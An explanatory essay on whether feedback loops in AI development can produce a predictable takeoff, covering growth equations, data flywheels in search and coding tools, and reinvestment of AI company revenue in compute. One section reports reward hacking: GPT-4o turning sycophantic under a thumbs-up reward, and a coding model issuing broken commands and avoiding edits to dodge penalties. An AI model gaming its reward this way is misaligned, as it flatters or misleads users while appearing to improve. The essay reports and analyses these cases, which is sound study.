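# Positive feedback loops in AI development and whether their takeoff can be predicted

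## What a feedback loop is and how its strength is measured

In a positive feedback loop, the output of a process returns as an input and strengthens the process. AI development contains several such loops. People who use an AI product supply data that can improve it, and the revenue they bring in buys more chips. AI systems write research code and help design new chips. Laboratories with strong results attract strong researchers, who tend to produce more strong results. Most technologies have had loops like these at some point, usually without reaching self-sustaining acceleration, in which growth keeps speeding up with no increase in outside inputs such as human researchers or purchased chips. A takeoff is the transition from ordinary growth to self-sustaining acceleration.

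The loop in which AI improves AI is usually called "recursive self-improvement", but the term does little to distinguish the two cases. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes that some people use it for any feedback, others only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and others for AI development that runs without humans. A number for the strength of the feedback would be more useful than any of these definitions.

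A microphone near its own loudspeaker illustrates how a feedback loop's strength can be measured. Sound enters the microphone, comes out of the speaker, and travels back to the microphone. If it returns at 90 percent of its original loudness, the echo dies away, but if it returns at 110 percent, it gets louder with each trip until the amplifier reaches its limit. Each trip also takes time. Ord (2026) calculates in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that with 30 metres between microphone and speaker, the volume would rise in steps lasting about a tenth of a second each. In AI development, the steps can last months or years.

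### Compute, efficiency and elasticity

Most feedback loops in AI depend on computing power, or compute, which developers divide among three uses. Training compute builds a model, experimental compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs finished models, including any that do research. A shortage of one can hold back a loop even when the others are plentiful.

Better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency, written A below, is the inverse of that compute, so A doubles when the compute needed halves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, A grew at a continuous rate of a little over 0.9 per year.

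Economists measure how strongly one thing depends on another with elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 percent change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. Elasticities along a chain multiply. If 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 0.5 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability raises the rate of new discoveries by 1.2 percent, then the feedback around the whole loop is 0.5 times 1.2, or 0.6. A low elasticity at any step therefore weakens the whole loop, and an elasticity of zero at any step means there is no feedback.

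### The growth equation

The simplest model of a loop makes the rate of improvement depend on the level already reached:

dA/dt = k · A^e

The left-hand side is the increase in A per unit of time. The constant k scales that rate, and the exponent e is the loop gain. It is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when A is 1 percent higher, counting every effect around the loop. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k · A^(e−1), and the sign of e − 1 determines which of the three regimes applies.

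If e is below one, the growth rate falls as A rises. A still increases, but more slowly than an exponential, although the increases themselves get larger over time if e is above zero. If e is exactly one, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If e is above one, the growth rate rises with A, and in this idealised model A becomes infinite at a finite date.

Three hypothetical loops all start at A = 1 with a growth rate of 1 per year, close to the pace in the GPT-2 example, and differ only in their gain.

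| Loop gain | A after 1 year | A after 2 years | A after 5 years | Growth rate in year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 58 | 0.67 per year |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | 1 per year |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | 2 per year |

The loop with a gain of 1.1 grows to infinity at year ten. By then, the loop with a gain of 0.9 has reached 1,024, a level the faster loop passed at year five.

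After one year, though, the highest figure exceeds the lowest by only about 11 percent. An observer whose measure of AI progress is off by 10 percent could not tell which of the three loops was running, and the error is often larger. Ord calls the behaviour near the borderline "exquisitely sensitive" to small differences. He adds that the exponent may not stay constant, so a measurement over one stretch of growth applies only to that stretch. A gain above one today is evidence for a runaway and a gain below one is evidence against it, but neither is enough to establish what will happen with further growth.

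### Rising difficulty

A loop with strong feedback can still fade, because the easy discoveries come first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from AI of discoveries that brought large gains but can be made only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

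The economist Charles Jones put this into a growth model in 1995, and most recent work on AI loops starts from it:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant and L is research effort. The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder each advance makes the next one. If L stays fixed and β is above zero, growth slows.

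If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, each gain in efficiency lets those chips supply more research labour, so L rises in proportion to A. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation and gets a loop gain of 1 + λ − β, where the λ term comes from feedback and the −β term from difficulty.

With feedback of 0.6 and drag of 0.7, the loop gain is 0.9, which is the fading case in the table. Without the feedback, the gain would be 0.3, and A would reach about 8.6 after five years instead of 58. The feedback therefore multiplies five years of progress nearly sevenfold, even though the loop still fades. If the drag fell to 0.5 and the feedback stayed the same, the gain would be 1.1.

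Much of the literature reports a different quantity, the returns-adjusted gain, which is the feedback divided by the drag, or λ/β. In the two examples it is 0.6/0.7, about 0.86, and 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. The loop gain, 1 + λ − β, and the returns-adjusted gain both exceed one exactly when λ exceeds β, but the loop gain's distance from one is β times that of the returns-adjusted gain. A published gain of 1.2 can therefore mean two different things, and the notation makes them easy to confuse. Ord uses r for the exponent in the growth equation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses r for the returns-adjusted gain, as does Forethought's research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which explains r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles.

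The returns-adjusted gain has the practical advantage that it depends less on how capability is measured. Capability has no natural unit, and changing the scale changes the loop gain. If someone reported the square of A instead of A, a loop gain of 1.1 would become 1.05, but the returns-adjusted gain would stay at 1.2 because feedback and drag would shrink by the same factor. This is why Tadepalli estimates ratios. Logarithmic scales cause a bigger problem. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Anyone who claims that a loop gain exceeds one therefore needs to say what A measures.

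The gain of a real loop also changes over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. If two necessary steps each use half the compute and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that step comes to need no compute. Some components are also close to their limits. Code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Forethought concludes that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-shaped curve. Because the gain can change, Tadepalli distinguishes local acceleration (a gain above one now) from an explosion, which requires the gain to stay above one as A keeps rising.

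### Burtsev's reproduction number and the cycle time

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the same threshold by a route that resembles epidemiology. An infection spreads when each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev asks whether a small improvement in AI research ability leads, one development cycle later, to a further improvement larger than itself. The reproduction number is

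R = χ · a / σ

where a is the potential feedback from better AI to research productivity, χ is the fraction of it that survives the development process, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so σ plays the part of β in Jones's equation and R is a returns-adjusted gain with its numerator split in two. The split is useful. A laboratory whose AI proposes twice as many experiments gains little if it cannot run or check them, and χ records that loss separately from any weakness in the AI.

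The overall pace of research does not appear in the formula. More money, chips or people speed up both the feedback and the hardening, leaving their ratio unchanged, so fast progress does not prove a gain above one. If the fading loop in the earlier example, with its gain of 0.9, starts with a growth rate of 2 per year instead of 1, it reaches 1,024 after five years, the same level as the loop with a gain of 1.1. By then its growth rate has fallen from 2 to 1, while the other loop's has risen from 1 to 2. A loop whose gain is only just above one can also look like ordinary growth at first, because it accelerates so slowly.

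Burtsev's simulations suggest that feedback can bring milestones forward by years even if R never rises above the threshold of one, or does so only briefly. They use a single research actor, a fixed frontier that gets harder to approach, and a delay of half a year. "AGI" (broadly competent AI) is placed halfway to the frontier and "ASI" (AI far beyond that) at 80 percent of the way. Burtsev sets the model without feedback to reach AGI in year 24, to fit expert surveys, and it then reaches ASI in year 96. Weak feedback that never lifts R above one still brings ASI forward to year 74. In a stronger case, R starts at 0.75, rises slightly above one as more of the potential feedback takes effect, and drops below one again before AGI as difficulty increases. This brings AGI forward to year 13 and ASI to year 25. With the strongest feedback, AGI arrives after 4.5 years and ASI less than six months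 later. The dates are only illustrative because no data determine the feedback values. The more informative result is that feedback brought ASI forward by far more years than AGI.

Once R is above one, the speed of amplification depends on the cycle time, which is the time between making an improvement and using it to make the next one. However much effort a laboratory adds, an initial improvement can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle (in Burtsev's notation, the growth rate cannot exceed ln R/τ, where τ is the cycle time). With R = 1.2 and a three-month cycle, the improvement can at most about double in a year. With the same R and a two-year cycle, it can grow by at most about 10 percent a year. This is one reason Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, where developers can use an improved system almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years because of the factories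 and construction it requires.

Accounting for cycle time also removes the infinity from the growth equation, which assumes that every improvement feeds back instantly. Suppose the loop with a gain of 1.1 returns its improvements only once a year. A then reaches about 47 after five years, compared with 1,024 in the continuous version, and about 7,900 after ten years, when the continuous version diverges. Ord proves that if the cycle time has any minimum above zero, A cannot become infinite at a finite date, however strong the feedback. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord guesses that growth rates will rise while automation shortens the cycle, that growth will then become a fast but steady exponential once the cycle stops shrinking, and that it will eventually plateau.

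How short one cycle of a feedback loop can get is an open question. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, though developers can improve an existing model repeatedly after its main training. Ord estimates that AI loops take anywhere from seconds, for rewriting the software around a model, to decades, for replacing the machines that print chips. Ord suspects that the shortest loops run out of improvements soonest because they change so little of the whole process.

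### Good's argument and its missing step

The idea that a feedback loop in AI might run away predates these models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

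The word "unquestionably" is too strong. If a machine can design a better successor, a feedback loop exists, but its gain is still unknown. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reconstructed the argument premise by premise and found that it rests on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In the growth equation, this amounts to assuming a gain of at least one. Chalmers thought the argument deserved to be taken seriously, but he described how the thesis could fail. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might allow only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine would still design a better one, as Good said, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting level. Intelligence might also have an upper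 limit, or might be a poor guide to skill at design.

Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that even fully automating AI research need not produce an explosion if ideas become harder to find or some input runs short. Good could still be right about AI, but the question has to be settled by measurement rather than deduction. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation currently puts the AI research loop below the threshold.

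Good's inference also includes no timescale. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an argument he traces to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If computing speed doubles after every two years of research work, and the researchers run on the computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and the whole series takes four years. The acceleration comes entirely from the shrinking cycle time. Either explosion could in principle happen without the other.

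### Whether, when and how fast

"Can a takeoff be predicted?" is really several questions, and they call for different measurements.

A takeoff requires the gain to rise above one and stay there long enough to matter. Forecasting a takeoff therefore requires estimating the strength of each link in the loop and of whatever slows the loop. The result can also depend on where the forecaster draws the loop's boundary, since laboratories that learn from each other may have a combined gain above one even if none does alone.

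When an explosion begins depends on how the gain changes over time. A forecaster might be confident that automating the last human step in a loop would push the gain past one without knowing what year that will happen. People may also notice the crossing long after it happens. Chan and colleagues ask companies for estimates of bottlenecks and returns to research to assess how likely an explosion is. To assess its onset, they ask for the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of algorithmic progress.

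The speed of a takeoff depends on the starting growth rate, how far the gain exceeds one, and the cycle time. Forethought splits the question of speed into how abrupt the transition is, how large the first speed-up is, whether progress then accelerates, how high the growth rate eventually climbs, and where it levels off.

The closer the gain is to one, the more precisely it must be measured to predict whether and when the loop will diverge. In the growth equation with a starting rate of 1 per year, growth diverges at year 20 if the gain is 1.05, year 10 if it is 1.1, and year 5 if it is 1.2. An estimate of 1.1, give or take 0.15, therefore covers everything from a loop that fades to one that diverges in four years. The same margin of error around an estimate of 0.3 or 3 would leave no doubt about whether the gain was above or below one.

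## User data that improves the product

Some products get better because people use them. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, give the example of Google Maps, where better traffic predictions attract more drivers, who supply the data for better predictions. Businesses call this loop a data flywheel. Its strength depends mainly on two numbers, and researchers have measured both for web search.

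### The gain of a data flywheel

The loop has three links. Use produces data, data improves the product, and a better product attracts more use. Assume for simplicity that every hour of use yields the same amount of data. The second link then has a learning exponent, a, which is the percentage by which quality rises when accumulated data rises by 1 percent. The third has a demand response, b, the percentage by which use rises when quality is 1 percent higher. Both are elasticities, so they multiply. If D is the accumulated data, quality is proportional to D^a and use to D^(ab), and because use is what adds data,

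dD/dt = k · D^(ab)

This is the same growth equation with data in place of algorithmic efficiency, and the loop gain is ab. If we track quality instead of data, ab is the returns-adjusted gain, where b is the feedback and 1/a is the drag.

Suppose that ten times the data raises quality by 12 percent. Then 10^a = 1.12, and a is about 0.05. For the gain to exceed one, use would have to rise by more than 20 percent for each 1 percent increase in quality. If use rose by only 2 percent, the gain would be 0.1. A product on the market ten times as long would then have about 13 times the data, compared with 10 times without feedback, and its quality would be 13 percent higher instead of 12.

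Only some user data improve the product for new users. Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning across users, as in Google Maps, from learning about a single user, as when a smart thermostat learns one household's habits. The second kind makes existing customers reluctant to leave but doesn't help new ones.

### Web search

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) estimates both links for Microsoft's search engine Bing to address an antitrust question. Google holds about 90 percent of the world market, and regulators suspect that its larger stock of search data keeps rivals out.

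To study the learning link, the researchers took 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and followed them for a year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result. They counted only the changes in this rate that came from Bing changing its top result, because people who search for a news event on the first day differ from those who search a month later, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading.

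Each doubling of the number of searches added roughly the same amount to the click-through rate. With access to Google's data, Bing's rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. The fitted curve implies a learning exponent of about 0.036 at Bing's current scale, and the comparison with Google implies a slightly lower one. At 0.036, the loop could sustain itself only if each 1 percent gain in quality raised use by at least about 28 percent. Allcott and colleagues note that He and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect, a gain of about 2 percentage points when a query went from 300 to 1,900 searches, compared with 1.5 on the Allcott curve.

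Evidence for the demand link, the effect of search quality on usage, came from a field experiment with 2,354 desktop users. The researchers offered some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, and 58 percent of them did. For a random subset, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's unpaid results. These people rated Bing's results as less relevant, but Bing's share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 9 points.

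Allcott and colleagues then simulated the full loop, in which market share affects quality and quality affects market share. The feedback enlarged the effects of other changes by only about 1 percent, so a policy that directly moved 10 points of market share would move about 10.1 in total. Since a loop with gain g multiplies an outside change by 1/(1 − g), this corresponds to a gain of about 0.01. In the simulation, giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's share of US desktop search unchanged at 88.9 percent.

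The researchers call this part of their work speculative, and the demand estimate is rough. But the feedback remained minor even when they ran the simulation with the largest demand response their data allow. An estimate this far below one can be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion.

Google has the most data and the most users, but the feedback loop between them explains almost none of its dominance. A third of the people who accepted payment to try Bing chose to keep it afterwards, which suggests that many Google users have never found out whether they like it. In the simulation, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent if users were fully informed and attentive.

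It is harder to say how far the result applies to AI models. Search was a mature product by the time of the study, and a language model might learn more from its users than a ranking algorithm does from clicks. Programmers who pay for a coding tool might also care more about quality than people using a search engine.

### Products that train on live use

Cursor, an AI coding tool, has published unusually detailed accounts of training on user behaviour. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. They train the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that is rewarded. In their simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected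 one, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is p − 0.25, so the model maximizes its expected reward by making suggestions only when p exceeds 25 percent.

The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which helps users concentrate but is different from learning more about programming.

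Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it. In a randomised comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

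A five-hour cycle allows more than 1,700 rounds a year, but these produce runaway improvement only if the gain is above one. The published figures do not establish this, because they only compare a new model with an old one. They do not show how the improvement varied with the amount of data, or whether it led people to use Composer more. Composer also still learns mainly in simulated coding environments. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate users' problems, so users contribute partly by giving developers a better idea of what to simulate.

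User data have since gone into a much more general model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that Grok 4.5, which Cursor built with SpaceX's AI unit, was trained partly on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" about how programmers and AI agents work. Cursor did not publish a comparison with the same model trained without those data, so their contribution is unknown. It also left its own coding benchmark out of the results, because an old copy of Cursor's code was accidentally included in the training data and gave the model an advantage.

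Driverless cars are another common example of products that could learn from use. Hagiu and Wright list Waymo, Cruise and Mobileye among the companies that make such products, but their paper is theoretical and contains no driving data. A learning exponent would have to measure the effect of accumulated miles alone. A falling crash rate would not isolate that effect, because sensors, software and simulation can improve over the same period. The effect of better driving on demand is also hard to isolate, because the number of rides also depends on how many cars a company has and where it is allowed to operate.

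### Increasing returns, then decreasing returns

People who work with data tend to believe both that companies with more data pull ahead and that the first few observations are worth the most. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) shows how both can be true of the same company at different times.

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, firms use data to predict the best way to make a product, which drifts over time. Each sale gives the firm a noisy clue. Better predictions improve the product, which makes it worthwhile to produce more, and the extra sales yield more clues. A firm with little data can get stuck because its product is too poor to sell in the quantities that would improve it. It may choose to sell at a loss for a while to collect data. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became profitable. Once past this stage, the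 firm grows quickly and then levels off.

The levelling off occurs because forecast error cannot fall below zero, and some of what determines quality is chance that no amount of data can predict. In the model, a firm's knowledge is measured by its precision, the inverse of the average squared error in its forecast of the drifting target. Raising precision from 1 to 2 cuts the error by 0.5, while raising it from 10 to 20 takes ten times as much new information and cuts the error by only 0.05.

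Old data also lose value as the target moves, and a large stock loses proportionally more. Suppose this drift adds 0.1 to the squared error in each period, and precision is the inverse of squared error. Without new data, a precision of 1 falls by 9 percent, to 0.91, while a precision of 10 falls by half, to 5. A firm that stops collecting data cannot have a precision above 10 in the next period, however much it knows today.

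In this model, "increasing returns" is a weaker condition than takeoff. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that, in the early stage, a firm's net inflow of knowledge rises with the knowledge it already has. In the growth equation, that requires only a gain above zero. The result also depends on particular conditions, including low costs of adjusting to new data, and with other parameter values returns diminish from the start. A forecaster who measured a young product in its steep phase and extended the curve would therefore overestimate the feedback loop's effect.

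In one exception that matters for AI, the model allows growth to continue if data feed research and development, so that each period's discoveries add permanently to the last. Most user data probably don't work this way, since knowing which suggestions programmers accept improves those suggestions and little else. But data on how programmers work also train models to write software, which is a large part of AI research. Cursor says that groups of AI agents built the training environments for Grok 4.5, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. To the extent that user data improved those agents, the data contributed to a different loop, in which AI helps build AI, and that loop's gain has to be estimated separately.

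### Leaks

A flywheel also weakens when the data fail to reach the model, or when competitors get the benefit without the users.

Some customers refuse to share their data. If half refuse, however many customers there are, quality in the earlier example is about 3 percent lower, but the exponent and the gain are unchanged. Refusal has a larger effect if it becomes more common as the product spreads, for instance because later customers are large companies with confidential code. According to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, concern about confidential data arose inside Cursor in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit launched a personal agent in August 2026.

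*Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect* models a firm that hires another company to build its algorithm. In the model, extra user data change how hard the contractor works to improve the product, and beyond a certain point, collecting more data per user can lower the firm's profit.

A competitor can also gain users by buying the company that serves them. SpaceX completed its $60 billion acquisition of Cursor in August 2026, as Moon reported in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026). The price also covers staff, revenue and a brand, so it isn't a measure of what the data are worth. Cursor (2026) said SpaceX's computing power would let it build stronger models, which suggests that it had more data than it could make full use of. The purchase may also have reduced goodwill among developers. SpaceX has since renamed the tool Grok Build,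 and Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, points out that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about whose model it ran.

Model-generated data can replace data from people. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes a longer training run for Grok 4.5's successor, using selected model-generated text. Cursor also had Grok 4.5 produce new versions of the worked examples that the next model would imitate, and removed the bad ones with other model-based checks. To the extent this works, a developer with few users can make up for the shortage of user data with compute.

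The most direct leak is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Much of what a company has learned from its users shows up in its model's answers, so a competitor who can collect enough answers can copy some of that knowledge without having the users. This weakens the demand link, because people choose between products by comparing them. If half of every improvement soon reaches the competition, the lead grows half as fast, and a gain of 0.1 becomes roughly 0.05. Distillation can hold back a single leader without slowing AI progress as a whole, because it spreads the knowledge across the industry.

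### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

Users' reactions are an imperfect measure of quality, so training a model to get better reactions can make the product worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing too readily. OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the new reward weakened the influence of older ones. Before the launch, some testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but users in trials had liked it, and OpenAI released the update, which it later withdrew.

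The trials could not easily have caught the problem because OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that had just become a training reward. A model that has learned to please people in the moment will also get good ratings in a trial. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

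Cursor ran into a similar problem with Composer. The company at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, since they are trying to get something done. That is plausible for code, which has to run and which other people will read, but less so for conversation, where a flattering answer may never be tested.

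The learning exponent in the flywheel's gain may therefore be too high, or even have the wrong sign, if it is measured on ratings. The demand link can also be misleading if people use a flattering product more for a while but trust it less later.

### The missing measurement for frontier models

No public study appears to have measured the whole loop for a frontier language model. The search study covers every link, but its estimate for the complete loop is rough. Cursor's results show that user feedback can improve a model, so a is above zero for those products, but they don't measure b.

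A laboratory could measure both how much user data improves a model and how much a better model increases use. It would train copies of a model on different amounts of user data, with everything else the same, and compare their quality. It would then randomly assign users to the copies and record how much people used each one. Because frontier training runs are expensive to repeat, the laboratory would probably have to compare smaller models or vary the data only in the last stage of training, and the result might not hold at full scale.

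Testing the second step, whether a better model brings in more use, could take most of a year, because people can take months to switch products. In another part of the search experiment, people accepted $10 to make Bing their default for two days, after which they were free to go back. Bing's share among them was 66 percent after a week, 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months. A company that releases a new model every five hours can measure within days whether users accept its edits, but a model tested for its effect on use would be long out of date before the experiment ended.

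## Revenue and investment that buy more compute

Paying users supply money as well as data, and a company can buy chips with the money even if it learns nothing from the data. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), published in January by OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes the resulting loop, in which compute produces stronger models, stronger models bring in more customers, and their payments fund the next round of compute. Nearly every growing company reinvests like this, so the loop's existence is not evidence that its gain is above one.

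### The delay at each step

A better model can raise revenue within weeks, because many customers pay by use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers on such terms. (An S-1 is the prospectus that a company files before selling shares to the US public.)

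AI companies can raise money from investors before they earn it as revenue. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and each sum was several times the company's revenue in the previous year.

Getting chips and power is the slowest step in this loop. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes one group of Anthropic contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and another group that start between 2028 and 2031. Once the chips are running, training the next model takes at least another three months.

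These delays slow the loop greatly. Suppose a company's compute would triple every year if its revenue bought chips instantly. With a two-year wait for delivery, the same spending makes compute grow only about 1.6-fold a year. To keep tripling, the company has to place orders nine times as large, based on the revenue it expects two years later. This is why AI companies' commitments look so large next to their current sales, and why the loop depends on people willing to finance orders before that revenue arrives.

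### When reinvestment accelerates

Let K be a company's compute, and suppose its revenue is proportional to K^t. The exponent t is the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute. If the company spends a fixed share of revenue on new compute at a fixed price, then

yearly increase in K = k · K^t

This is the same growth equation with a loop gain of t, so growth accelerates by itself only if t exceeds one. Each doubling of compute raises the growth rate by 7 percent if t is 1.1 and lowers it by 7 percent if t is 0.9.

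The constant k combines revenue per unit of compute, the share reinvested and the price of chips. It determines how fast the company grows but doesn't affect whether growth accelerates. Chips also wear out or become obsolete, which lowers the growth rate but doesn't change the threshold.

### Compute and revenue at OpenAI

Friar gives three years of figures for OpenAI. The revenue is annualised, meaning the yearly total if the current pace held.

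| Year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Compute grew 9.5-fold over the period and revenue about tenfold, so t is roughly ln 10 / ln 9.5, or 1.02. This is so close to the threshold that rounding alone could put it on either side. If the 0.2 gigawatts for 2023 was rounded from 0.15, t would be 0.91, and if it was rounded from 0.25, t would be 1.14.

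The exponent t also depends on the unit used for compute. Gigawatts measure the electricity that the chips draw, and newer chips do more calculation per watt. If efficiency improved by 40 percent a year, for example, OpenAI's compute measured in calculations grew nearly 19-fold and t was only about 0.8. Cheaper calculation makes up for the lower exponent, but most of the drop in cost comes from chip designers and manufacturers, so it is an outside input for OpenAI.

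Unmet demand is another reason to expect t to be near one. OpenAI uses part of its compute to serve customers, and if it has been turning demand away, as Friar's account suggests, revenue would track compute even if the models never improved. Once OpenAI had met that demand and had to cut prices to sell more, t would fall.

Even if t is slightly above one, OpenAI's own revenue would drive the loop slowly. Fortune (2025) put the company's infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts, or $47 billion per gigawatt. If a gigawatt brings in $10 billion a year and OpenAI spends none of it on staff or electricity, that revenue could buy about 0.21 gigawatts of new capacity, which is growth of about 21 percent a year. OpenAI's compute tripled each year, so investors and the suppliers who built data centres and rented them to the company must have funded most of the difference.

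### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue. The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and most of the Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The adjusted margins exclude items such as stock-based pay, and the two companies may adjust differently.

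| | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth over previous quarter | 18% | almost 50% | 144% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |

OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter, compared with $2.50 in the second. Its adjusted loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, because the business was larger. In terms of the growth equation, the company is spending more than its revenue, which requires outside money.

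Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs with revenue. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It attributed the change mainly to compute bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year deals. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge, recorded because notes convertible into its shares had become more valuable.

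Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. That total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Some of the contracts run for as long as 20 years, so the annual burden is smaller than the total suggests, but Anthropic can meet it only by growing a lot, as the company states in its prospectus.

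### Why the correlation does not reveal the gain

The calculation used for OpenAI gives a very different result for Anthropic. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 1,300 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its cost of serving customers rose 135 percent. If that cost is used as a proxy for compute, t is about 3.1, which would imply very sharp acceleration, but growth slowed in the next quarter.

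The calculation mostly measures things other than the effect of additional compute on revenue. Anthropic was winning customers with better models, and it spent four times as much on computing and infrastructure for research ($9.7 billion) as on serving customers ($2.4 billion). Better algorithms, higher prices and a rival's mistakes can all raise revenue without any new chips, but the estimate counts all of these gains as the result of compute.

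Revenue and compute would rise together even if extra chips did nothing for sales, because a company that expects strong sales orders more chips. Friar writes that OpenAI "firmly" believes more compute would have brought faster growth. The loop depends on this causal claim, but the correlation doesn't show whether it is true.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that most laboratory budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. If investors become more optimistic about AI, a laboratory can spend more on compute and also on sales staff and discounts, so the optimism raises both compute and revenue.

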